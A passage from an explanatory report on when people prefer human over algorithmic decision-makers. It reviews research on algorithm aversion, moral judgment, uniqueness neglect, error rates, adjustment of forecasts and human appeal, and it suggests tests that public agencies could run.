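Nobody in the survey stood to pay a fine or miss a drug trial, and people who earn money through an online platform may be unusually comfortable with software. The respondents also had no option of a human who reviews the algorithm's decision. One incident outside the experiment does suggest how little it can take to make people want that. The software rejected respondents who failed an attention check, which cost them a payment of 50 cents, and more than twenty of them wrote to ask the researchers to overrule it. (A rejection also hurts a worker's rating on the site, so they had more than 50 cents to lose.)

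### Moral judgment

If moral weight explains the demand, people should object to machines that make moral decisions even when the results are good. Bigman and Gray tested this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Some participants rated how acceptable it was for a human to make a decision, and others rated how acceptable it was for a machine, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
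|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | 3.53 | 1.90 |

People judged the human more favorably every time, including when the child recovered. In the drone study, the difference was about as large after a successful strike as after one that killed four children. So people weren't objecting only because they expected the machine to produce worse results.

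Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both reason and feel. Participants rated the parole computer's capacity to feel at an average of 1.20 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for a human committee, and those who saw less mind in the decider also tended to find its role less acceptable. But this correlation doesn't show that perceived feelings cause acceptance. When the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, ratings of its capacity to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95, while acceptance barely changed, from 2.29 to 2.43. They suspect that an emotional machine unnerves people, which could have cancelled out any gain in acceptance.

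These experiments can't separate moral weight from the size of the loss, because they include no decision with a large loss and little moral content. In the table, people objected more to the machine in parole than in surgery, although the surgery put a child's life at risk, which hints that the size of the loss doesn't fully explain the objections. The wording may have contributed to this difference, since participants read that parole depends on remorse and on the victims' emotional testimony, a description that strongly suggests a computer is unsuited to the decision.

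Even with a child's life at risk, participants did not always prefer a human. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it, although the stakes were the same. However, the higher rate made no reliable difference when participants rated a single decider instead of choosing between two, so the comparison seems to matter.

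A task can seem unsuitable for a machine even when it has no moral weight. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Judging who makes a good date is subjective because people can disagree about the answer, whereas a weather forecast is uncertain but has a right answer. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, add that consumers often assume algorithms will be less effective where humans rely on intuition or emotion, in which case their preference for a human is partly a belief about performance.

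People's views of which tasks are subjective can also change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes a field test of advertisements for an algorithm's dating advice. People clicked more often when the advertisement presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date. The two field tests together reached more than 56,000 people, according to Castelo and colleagues, which makes a chance result unlikely. But people who click on an advertisement haven't committed to following the advice, let alone to accepting a decision they can't refuse.

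The clearest evidence against moral weight as the explanation comes from an experiment with very little money at stake. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. Each participant was then paired with another and chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their combined earnings. The human was an uninvolved third person, and the algorithm drew on 506 people's answers about what division they considered fair. There was no correct division, because people disagree about whether luck, effort and talent deserve a reward.

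Participants chose the algorithm over the human about 64% of the time. They don't seem to have chosen it for its impartiality. In some sessions, everyone learned which of two paintings the others preferred. This gave the human a possible reason to play favorites, but the algorithm was no more popular in those sessions.

After learning the results, however, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's for fairness and satisfaction on a seven-point scale. The comparison controlled for how much each person had gained or lost, and for the algorithm's greater tendency to mix principles, for instance by rewarding talent but not effort. The algorithm did this in 13% of its decisions and humans in 3%. A department could therefore find that most clients choose an algorithm beforehand but are slightly less satisfied with its decisions than they would have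 been with a human's.

This experiment doesn't flatly contradict Bigman and Gray's. Its participants earned under €9 on average, so moral weight may matter only when the loss is also large. They may also have preferred the algorithm to one stranger's opinion because they saw it as something like a jury of several hundred people. Still, the result shows that people don't always want a human to make moral decisions.

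### Being a special case

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge propose that patients resist AI because they fear it will overlook what is unique about them. They call this fear uniqueness neglect. In their experiments, people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider and were willing to pay less for it.

Several of the later experiments tested the explanation directly. Longoni and colleagues found more resistance among people who saw themselves as more unique. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalized, when it only supported a doctor's decision, and when the patient was someone else. That last result is especially useful here. A disease is just as dangerous to another patient, so if the size of the loss were the reason, people should have wanted a human for that patient too.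 (They may of course care less about a stranger's loss than about their own.)

People also weigh the fear of being overlooked against accuracy. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed three of the experiments, which covered skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker implantation. Participants used a seven-point scale on which 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favored the AI. When the AI was slightly better than the human, the averages were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25, and when it was much better they were 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48. On average, people thus preferred the better AI in all three, including for surgery. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT Sloan example, in which patients often prefer a doctor even to a more accurate system for skin cancer.

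Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that their claim of resistance applied only when all else is equal. On that reading, the two sides largely agree that people favor human providers but that enough extra accuracy outweighs this preference.

Patients may also overestimate how well they understand the way human doctors make decisions. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, reported in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge traced part of the resistance to medical AI to this illusion. Someone who thinks a doctor's reasoning is transparent will find an algorithm mysterious by comparison.

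### Hoping for a perfect answer

Uncertainty can make a less accurate human attractive for a different reason. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. Each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before, so the first departure from a perfect forecast bothers them most.

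Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* suggests that people who choose a human over an algorithm may be willing to take risks for exceptional accuracy, rather than averse to algorithms as such. Suppose displeasure equals the square root of the error, so that an error of 4 feels only twice as bad as an error of 1. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half causes an average displeasure of only 1.5, despite a larger average error of 4.5. Someone with these feelings would choose the human for the chance of a perfect answer. If the matter were more predictable and the algorithm were always off by 1, it would cause a displeasure of only 1, and the same person would choose the algorithm.

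This could affect aged-care assessments, where a result can be off by one funding level or several. A client might accept a human assessor whose mistakes are larger on average, and so risk losing more hours of care. The mechanism has less room to affect yes-or-no decisions such as parole, where a wrong result can't be close to the right one.

Little new evidence on these mechanisms appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) argues that people care more about being right than about how wrong they are on average. It extends the idea to numerical predictions, such as a day's high temperature, but isn't an independent replication. The experiments on perceived mind predate the spread of chatbots, and people who talk to one every day might no longer rate a machine's capacity to feel at 1.2 out of 5.

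### Familiar tasks

People have often never seen a computer make high-stakes decisions, so they could be responding to novelty rather than stakes. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, asked about 18 decisions, from choosing advertisements to setting prison sentences. No personality trait consistently predicted who wanted a human to decide. People who thought computers were good at complicated tasks were more willing to let them decide. For many of the decisions, so were people who had heard of computers making them. This link with familiarity was significant for 16 of the 18 decisions in one study but only 7 in the next. Telling people that a human could override the computer made no significant difference.

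One of the decisions was which patients to include in a kidney exchange, where people who need a transplant swap willing but unsuitable donors. Lives depend on this decision and it carries moral weight, yet the average answer was close to the midpoint between human and computer. After reading a short article about such exchanges, participants moved about half a point toward the computer on a five-point scale. A version that only mentioned that a computer could do the job also had this effect, so some participants may have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

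A further experiment suggests that people treat familiarity partly as a sign of competence. Participants who imagined learning that computers already ran kidney exchanges moved 0.78 points toward the computer. If they also read that nobody yet knew whether computers did it better, they moved 0.29 points toward the human. Familiarity with AI in general may not have the same effect, since Americans' openness to AI in their health care fell while their use of AI tools grew.

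### What follows if demand rises with the loss

The size of the potential loss is a poor predictor of demand for human control on its own. People were happier to let an algorithm decide on a $20,000 loan than on a $250 fine, and had no clear preference about who should allocate kidneys. The need to be treated as an individual is a better-supported explanation, because resistance to medical AI disappeared when researchers removed that concern. Moral weight probably matters too, as Li and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests, but it isn't enough by itself, since students let an algorithm divide their earnings. In surveys, high stakes seem to be largely a proxy for concerns about individuality and moral weight.

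A large loss may still strengthen a preference that people hold for one of these other reasons. Neither Bambauer and Risch nor Bigman and Gray can show whether it does, because they never varied the size of the loss while keeping the decision the same. A department could test this cheaply by asking one group about a $25 fine for an incomplete stop and another about a $2,500 fine for the same offense.

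In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch argue that their findings support risk-based regulation, because people respond to both error rates and stakes. But stakes alone are a poor guide. If people demand more human control as the potential loss grows, regardless of what the human contributes, their demand can be strongest where a human does the most harm, as with the imaginary disability pensions.

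In Bigman and Gray's surgery example, the computer succeeds 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, so if 100 patients insist on the doctor, 20 more operations would fail on average than if they had chosen the computer.

A demand for human control is more likely to match the risk when people make it because they feel their case is unique, since an algorithm may misjudge an unusual case, as it did for the Australians with motor neurone disease. But many people feel unique when nothing in their file is unusual. An official can check how often the feeling is justified by comparing what assessors learn in interviews with what the algorithm takes into account.

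## Checking whether seen errors and accuracy figures change it

A demand for human control can track risk only if it changes when people learn how well the algorithm performs. Most people learn this from a mistake they see or hear about, and few read error rates. In experiments, many people who watched an algorithm make mistakes chose a human who made larger ones instead. People who read error rates for both a human and an algorithm still leaned toward the human, but the rates affected their choices more than this preference did.

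### Betting on the worse forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 participants, who could earn money by relying on a statistical model. In three of the experiments, participants played a business school's admissions officer. They read information about a real student, such as test scores, essays and work experience, and guessed the student's percentile for success among classmates. In the other two, participants guessed a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. The model used the same information as the participants.

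Four of the experiments randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's practice forecasts and the true results, another saw a human's forecasts and the results, a third saw both sets of forecasts and the results, and a control group saw neither set. The human forecaster was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was another person. In the fifth experiment, everyone saw both sets of forecasts.

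Participants then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. In most versions of the student task, one choice covered ten forecasts, each worth $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the actual result. In the airline task, a perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error reduced that by 15 cents.

The model beat the humans in all five experiments. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet this group chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, and across the studies, most people who had seen it bet on the human. The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report make it possible to work out roughly how large the drop can have been:

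| Task | Human forecaster | Model's average error in practice | Human's average error in practice | Largest possible drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Participant | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 41 points |
| Students | Another person | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | 24 points |
| States | Participant | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | 13 points |
| States, larger repeat | Participant | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 16 points |

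The second row is the most relevant to public decisions, because benefit claimants don't decide their own cases. The drop was smaller for the states, where the model made about half as much error as the humans, so people may have taken its larger advantage into account. But the student experiments took place in a university laboratory and the airline experiments online, which could also explain the difference.

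Seeing a human's mistakes did not have the same effect. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.63 among people who saw both forecasters. Average confidence in the human was nearly the same in the two groups, at 2.70 and 2.66. People who saw both forecasters were therefore about equally confident in each, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

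Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. Guessing "50th percentile" for every student would have been off by about 25 percentiles on average, so the model was only slightly better than having no information. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but at its actual success rate it would have ranked about six perfectly. People who saw it perform lowered their estimate to between 15 and 16, which was still far too high.

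But a poor model can still be a better choice than one's own judgment. Participants who saw only the model's results had some excuse for choosing themselves, since they had no results of their own to compare, but those who saw both had no such excuse. In the larger airline experiment, they estimated that the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average and they themselves by 8.3, so as a group they knew the model was more accurate.

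Hoping for a perfect answer doesn't fully explain their choice either. Every group in that experiment thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. Even among participants who individually believed this, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

The evidence has some weak points. In the smaller airline experiment, the drop was not statistically reliable among people who had seen the model perform better. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger one partly because some earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results. The stakes were also lower than in choosing who decides on your pension or parole. In the first experiment, people would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own forecasts.

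### Before anyone sees a mistake

Logg and colleagues, who coined the term "algorithm appreciation", used the airline task but gave participants no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Overconfidence in one's own judgment may therefore explain part of what looks like a dislike of algorithms.

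In Logg and colleagues' advice-taking experiments, everyone received the same numerical advice, and only its stated source varied. People guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting a song's chart position, and 38% and 26% for predicting whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the last result. On average, the researchers expected people to move 14 percentage points further toward the human advice than toward the algorithm's.

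Logg and colleagues point out that these findings don't contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues. In the earlier experiments, too, people either preferred the model or were indifferent if they had not seen it perform. Together, the two papers suggest that people often trust an algorithm on forecasting tasks until they see it fail. But in an experiment by Dijkstra (1999), which Logg and colleagues cite, people continued to favor a computer system's advice after seeing it err.

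Professionals may be less receptive to algorithms than the public. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and to 301 members of the public. The professionals largely ignored advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. A department that surveys its clients about an algorithm could therefore be misled about how its own staff will use it.

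More recent evidence about the effects of experience is limited. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that prior experience lowered trust in a decision aid. Another paper, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), suggests a possible reason. In five experiments with 1,167 participants, people used an algorithm more when it was labelled "learning". Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also thought that humans were better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. If people assume that software never improves, they will treat its first error as a permanent defect. That assumption is correct for a fixed points table, which stays the same unless somebody changes it.

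### How much should one error count?

The more someone already knows about an algorithm's accuracy, the less a single error should change their mind. Suppose testers have checked 10,000 of its decisions and found 200 errors, a rate of 2.00%. If the next decision is wrong, the rate rises only to 2.01% (201 errors in 10,001 decisions), which is no reason to bring in a human.

A claimant who has never seen the test results has only a guess to start from. Statisticians often represent such a guess by a Beta distribution, whose two numbers work like imaginary past cases. Beta(1, 9) stands for one wrong decision and nine right ones, which gives an expected error rate of 1/10, or 10%. One real error adds to the first number:

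expected error rate after one error = (1 + 1) / (1 + 9 + 1) = 2/11 ≈ 18%

If this claimant thinks a caseworker gets 15% of decisions wrong, they have good reason to prefer the algorithm before the error and the caseworker after it. Nine correct decisions in a row would bring the estimate back to 10%. So the same mistake can justify a large reaction from the claimant and almost none from the department. The department can reduce that difference by publishing its tests.

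This calculation assumes that the claimant came across the case by chance, but journalists look for cases that went wrong. An algorithm that makes 200,000 assessments a year and errs once in 10,000 still makes about 20 errors, enough for a news story. There would also be a story if it erred a hundred times as often. A claimant who reads about an error therefore learns almost nothing about the error rate, but may learn from the details what kind of case the algorithm gets wrong.

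People are also likely to read too much into cases they come across by chance. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people expect even a small random sample to closely resemble the whole population. This "law of small numbers" applies to judgments about both humans and algorithms, so it can't explain why mistakes damage an algorithm's reputation more than a human's.

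### One fault, many cases

A better argument for reacting strongly to an algorithm's error is that software tends to repeat a mistake in every similar case.

Suppose an algorithm errs at random in 2% of cases, but there is a 1% chance that it also has a fault that gives everyone who changed jobs during the year a wrong result. Before anyone sees a mistake, the expected error rate for people who changed jobs is about 3%. Then one of them gets a wrong result. The chance that the fault exists is now:

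0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 34%

After a single error, the expected error rate for the next person who changed jobs rises to about 35%, more than ten times what it was, even though the algorithm's overall record may look excellent. So someone who stops trusting the algorithm after seeing it get a case like their own wrong may be reasoning well.

Still, the calculation is a better reason to investigate than to have a person make the decisions. If a second person who changed jobs also gets a wrong result, the chance of a fault rises to 96%, while a correct result would rule out a fault of this form. Checking a few similar cases takes much less work than having someone review all of them, and it might have exposed the averaged wage figures behind many of Michigan's wrongful fraud findings.

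Some faults can't be seen in individual cases. Bansak and Paulson mention a 2019 study that found evidence of racial bias in an algorithm a major US hospital system used to allocate specialized care. A patient who misses out on such care can't tell from their own result whether the algorithm treats other groups better, because finding that out requires comparing many patients.

### What reviewers never find out

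Officials who work with an algorithm every day see far more cases than the public does, but they may still not learn whether it works well. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyze this problem with a mathematical model in which a person, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy, supervises a machine that makes recommendations.

Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* explains that a doctor updates their opinion of a machine only when they find out whether it was right. When the doctor performs a biopsy the machine recommended, the result shows whether the machine was right. When the doctor overrules the machine and does nothing, there is no result, so their opinion doesn't change. If the machine recommends 100 biopsies and the doctor rejects 40, the doctor gets results for the 60 they accepted but none for the 40 they rejected,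 which would have shown whose judgment was better.

In some versions of the model, the doctor never makes up their mind about the machine and keeps overruling it occasionally. In others, the doctor may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Missing feedback can therefore lead to too much trust as well as too little, and a doctor who regularly overrules a good machine may not have disliked machines to begin with.

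The problem doesn't affect every override. If the machine advises against a biopsy and the doctor performs one anyway, the result shows which of them was right. A parole board can likewise learn from the prisoners it releases against an algorithm's advice, but it never finds out what the prisoners it kept in custody would have done. De Véricourt and Gurkan's work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real reviewers have this problem. A hospital could find out by arranging follow-up scans for a random sample of the patients for whom the doctor rejected a biopsy.

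### When people get the numbers

Bansak and Paulson's conjoint experiment showed respondents summary figures instead of individual mistakes. For pretrial release, each decider's profile gave the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after the decider mistakenly released them. It also gave false positive rates for white and minority defendants, which were the percentages of low-risk people in each group whom the decider wrongly kept in jail. The bank loan profiles gave the default rate and the percentages of low-risk applicants whom the decider wrongly turned down.

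The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance that respondents chose a decider. The first row covers respondents who compared a human with an algorithm, and the other rows combine all respondents.

| Change in the decider | Pretrial release | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Human instead of algorithm | +7.6 | +4.3 |
| Crime or default rate one point higher | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| Minority false positive rate one point higher | −0.8 | −3.6 |
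| White false positive rate one point higher | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates one point wider | −0.2 | −0.8 |

People prefer a human decision-maker, but a sufficiently accurate algorithm can outweigh that preference. For pretrial release, Bansak and Paulson calculate that the algorithm would need to lead to a crime rate 8 points lower. For loans, the table suggests that a default rate about one point lower would be enough.

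Respondents' beliefs about the real world also affected their choices, even though the profiles gave them the figures. In the pretrial scenario, about 40% of those comparing a human with an algorithm thought that human judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About 33% believed the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. The average preference for humans therefore combines two groups with different preferences, and it may partly reflect a suspicion that the real figures would differ from those in the profiles. It was also stronger among Republicans than among Democrats.

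Respondents' stated priorities and their choices differed most on fairness. Asked for their top priority in pretrial release, 26% named equal false positive rates for white and minority defendants, while 20% named low false positive rates. But their choices implied that low rates mattered more to them, since they valued closing a 20-point gap between the groups only about as much as cutting both groups' false positive rates by three points. No reduction in the gap would have made up for using an algorithm instead of a human.

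People may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or they may have given the answer they thought respectable. Respondents also had to work out the gap from the profiles themselves. However, neither college graduates nor people who spent longer on the survey gave it more weight, so the arithmetic probably wasn't the main obstacle. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they made the trade-off explicit. Support for algorithms that reduce unequal effects on different groups fell sharply as those algorithms became less accurate than the alternative.

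An official who asks the public about fairness without mentioning any loss of accuracy it would cause will probably overestimate how large a loss people would accept. The public's willingness to accept that loss doesn't determine how much fairness the law or justice requires.

### When people get a description

Other researchers have told people about the algorithm without giving its error rate. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports the six-country survey, which covered ten decisions and used nationally representative samples. A strong majority already preferred humans. A short account of the human's expertise raised that majority by 3 percentage points, and a brief account of the data behind the algorithm lowered it by 11. Giving both accounts lowered it by 8, the sum of the two separate effects.

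Earlier work suggested that people were easier to persuade. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) found that respondents were about equally divided between humans and algorithms, but shifted strongly toward the algorithm after reading a very brief account of its data. They called these findings highly preliminary. In their 2025 paper, people were again about equally divided. Many changed their minds when they learned more, but many others did not. People in the six-country survey may have held firmer opinions because the decisions were risky, or the earlier respondents may have been unusually open to algorithms.

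Among people in the six countries who had had good experiences with algorithms, information about the algorithm was associated with a reversal of the usual preference for humans. This is a correlation, and people who like algorithms may be more likely to remember their experiences as good.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, which means that about 56% of the time, someone who received an intervention would be more favorable to the algorithm than someone who did not. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55, or about 65% on the same measure.

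Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further research on two ways to reduce aversion to algorithms: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective. Neither involves telling people how often the algorithm is wrong. A department could use both to make a bad algorithm as popular as a good one, so less aversion is not necessarily an improvement.

### Why numbers seem to matter more

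Performance had large effects in Bansak and Paulson's experiment, while brief information had modest ones in the six countries, probably mainly because the two sets of respondents learned different things. People who see an error rate for each decider can tell which one is better, but people who are told only what data an algorithm uses, such as a million medical records, can still believe that their own doctor is more accurate. When participants in Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment learned the success rates, most came to prefer the computer.

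The effects are also large partly because the researchers chose a wide range of figures. Crime rates in the pretrial profiles ran from 10% to 50%, and a difference of 40 points changes the chance of being chosen by about 44 points. Real differences between humans and algorithms are usually smaller. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting health and behavior, in which algorithms outperformed humans by 10% on average. If an algorithm cut a crime rate and two false positive rates by a tenth, from 30% to 27% each, its chance of being chosen would rise by about 7.5 points. That would roughly cancel the human's advantage of 7.6 points, so the public might be evenly split when an algorithm has a typical lead in accuracy.

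A conjoint profile also gives people little to think about besides the figures. Bansak and Paulson's respondents saw three percentages and the type of decider, ten times in a row, and had no reason to doubt the numbers. A claimant may well doubt the same figures in a letter from the department that bought the software. Bansak and Paulson warn that it is hard to produce such evidence and establish its credibility.

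It is less clear why people who watched a model beat them still bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the results one at a time, without a total, and more of them might have been persuaded if told that the model had made half as much error as they had. But on average they already believed that the model made less error. Perhaps people find it harder to ignore a series of errors they have seen than a percentage.

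A department could test whether seeing error rates changes how often its clients request human review. It could include two rates in a randomly chosen half of its decision letters, one for the algorithm alone and one for the algorithm with a human reviewer, and compare the number of requests from each half. If the two rates are equal, clients believe them, and requests are just as common with the figures as without, clients probably want the human for some reason other than accuracy.

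## Checking whether people want to adjust or appeal the result

Clients who keep asking for human review after learning that it prevents no errors may want some power over the result. An algorithm's user, such as a forecaster or an investor, has this power if they can adjust its output before relying on it. An official has it if they can override the output in somebody else's case. The person affected by the decision has it if they have recourse, meaning a way to act on a decision already made, such as appealing it to a human. In Australia's aged-care system, the assessor would have the power to override and the family the power to appeal. Many experiments on control study users, so a department may learn more from them about its staff than about its clients.

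### Two percentiles of control

The best-known evidence comes from a follow-up to the experiments in which people bet against a model that had outperformed them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked on a math test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

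In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, one group had to choose between using a model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a third, who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely, without first choosing whether to use the model. They changed the forecasts by about 8 percentiles on average.

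A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the limit on adjustments:

| Limit on each adjustment | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The three groups with some control didn't differ reliably, although a limit of 2 percentiles leaves little room for correction. Someone who moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles, and participants used two-thirds of that allowance on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast, but not necessarily more of it. They didn't test limits below 2 percentiles or above 10.

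The basic effect holds for a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bike rentals with a model that was off by 80 bikes on average. When participants couldn't change its predictions, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% when they could move each prediction by up to 50 bikes. Showing people how the model worked made no reliable difference. Because an adjustment of 50 bikes is large next to an average error of 80, this experiment doesn't confirm that a token amount of control is enough.

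People also want to adjust forecasts that come from humans. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others those of another person. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. Someone who rejects an algorithm they can't adjust may therefore be objecting to losing the final say, whether to an algorithm or to another person.

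### Better or worse than what?

In both main experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who faced an all-or-nothing choice, because more of them used the model. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that adjustments made forecasts worse. They gave the same kind of task to 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Everyone chose between forecasts from an algorithm and forecasts from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the forecast they received became their answer. The other 184 could change the forecast as much as they liked.

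Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust the forecasts, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. But the average error was slightly higher with adjustment (18.0 percentiles) than without it (17.4). The way people adjusted is more worrying. They changed 63% of the forecasts overall, but only 60% of those that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. They also made smaller changes to the worst forecasts, by 9.6 percentiles on average instead of 11.3.

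These participants had little chance of recognizing the worst forecasts. They saw only the nine facts about each student that the algorithm used, and a forecast goes badly wrong when a student does much better or worse than those facts suggest. By contrast, an aged-care assessor who has visited someone at home may have information that the software lacks. Participants also never learned how accurate their answers were, which is common in real offices too. When asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, half of them answered above 85 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

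The two papers reach different results on accuracy largely because they compare adjustment with different alternatives. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants fell back on their own forecasts if they rejected the model, while Sele and Chugunova's would otherwise have submitted a fairly good forecast unchanged. A third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 818 people, allows both comparisons. In its second round, people chose how to forecast:

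| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 percentiles |
| Model, with free adjustment | 20.3 percentiles |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 percentiles |
| Model, with adjustment up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 percentiles |

Better forecasters may have chosen different methods from worse ones, so the table alone doesn't show the effect of adjustment. But the researchers assigned methods at random in the first round, and free adjustment still produced larger errors than no adjustment. Limited adjustment and no adjustment didn't differ reliably in either round.

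Giving caseworkers a limited power to adjust an algorithm's result could improve their decisions if they would otherwise ignore the algorithm, but it could add errors if they would otherwise follow it. An agency therefore has to ask what its staff would do without that power.

### Correcting errors or being heard

There are two main explanations for why people value this kind of control. One is that it can correct errors, as when an appeal reverses a wrong decision. The other is that it shows people respect and gives them a chance to put their case to whoever decides.

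The second explanation comes from research on procedural justice, which is about how fair people find the process behind a decision, rather than the decision itself. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some participants comment on a work goal before it was set, some only afterwards, and others not at all. People found the procedure fairer when they could comment, even if it was too late to change the goal. They found it fairest when they could comment beforehand, which suggests that they valued influence as well as being heard.

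Giving people a say may improve their opinion of an institution more than their satisfaction with the result. According to a review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the outcome is fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure is fair. A claimant who loses after a proper hearing may be just as unhappy about the money but think better of the department.

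Respect is a less convincing explanation for the forecasting experiments. Refusing to let someone change a prediction about a stranger's math score doesn't insult them. Participants may have wanted the result to feel partly their own, or hoped to correct a few forecasts that looked wrong. Testing the two explanations requires asking people whom the decision affects.

### What job seekers chose

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports such a test with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. In a conjoint experiment, each person chose between two AI hiring systems eight times. The descriptions randomly varied who made the decision and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also varied whether applicants got an explanation, could opt out by requesting a human evaluation from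 the start, or could appeal to a human after a rejection, and whether the system had an independent bias audit, which checks if it disadvantages particular groups.

The first column of figures shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents chose a system. The second shows how much that effect changed between the lowest and highest error rates.

| Feature | Effect | Change in the effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval for the change |
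|---|---|---|---|
| Human makes the final decision | +27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |

Respondents valued having a human make the final decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which added 28.5 points. The preference seems widespread. About 77% of respondents chose systems with a human at a higher rate than systems without one, although eight choices per person give only a rough measure of each person's preference.

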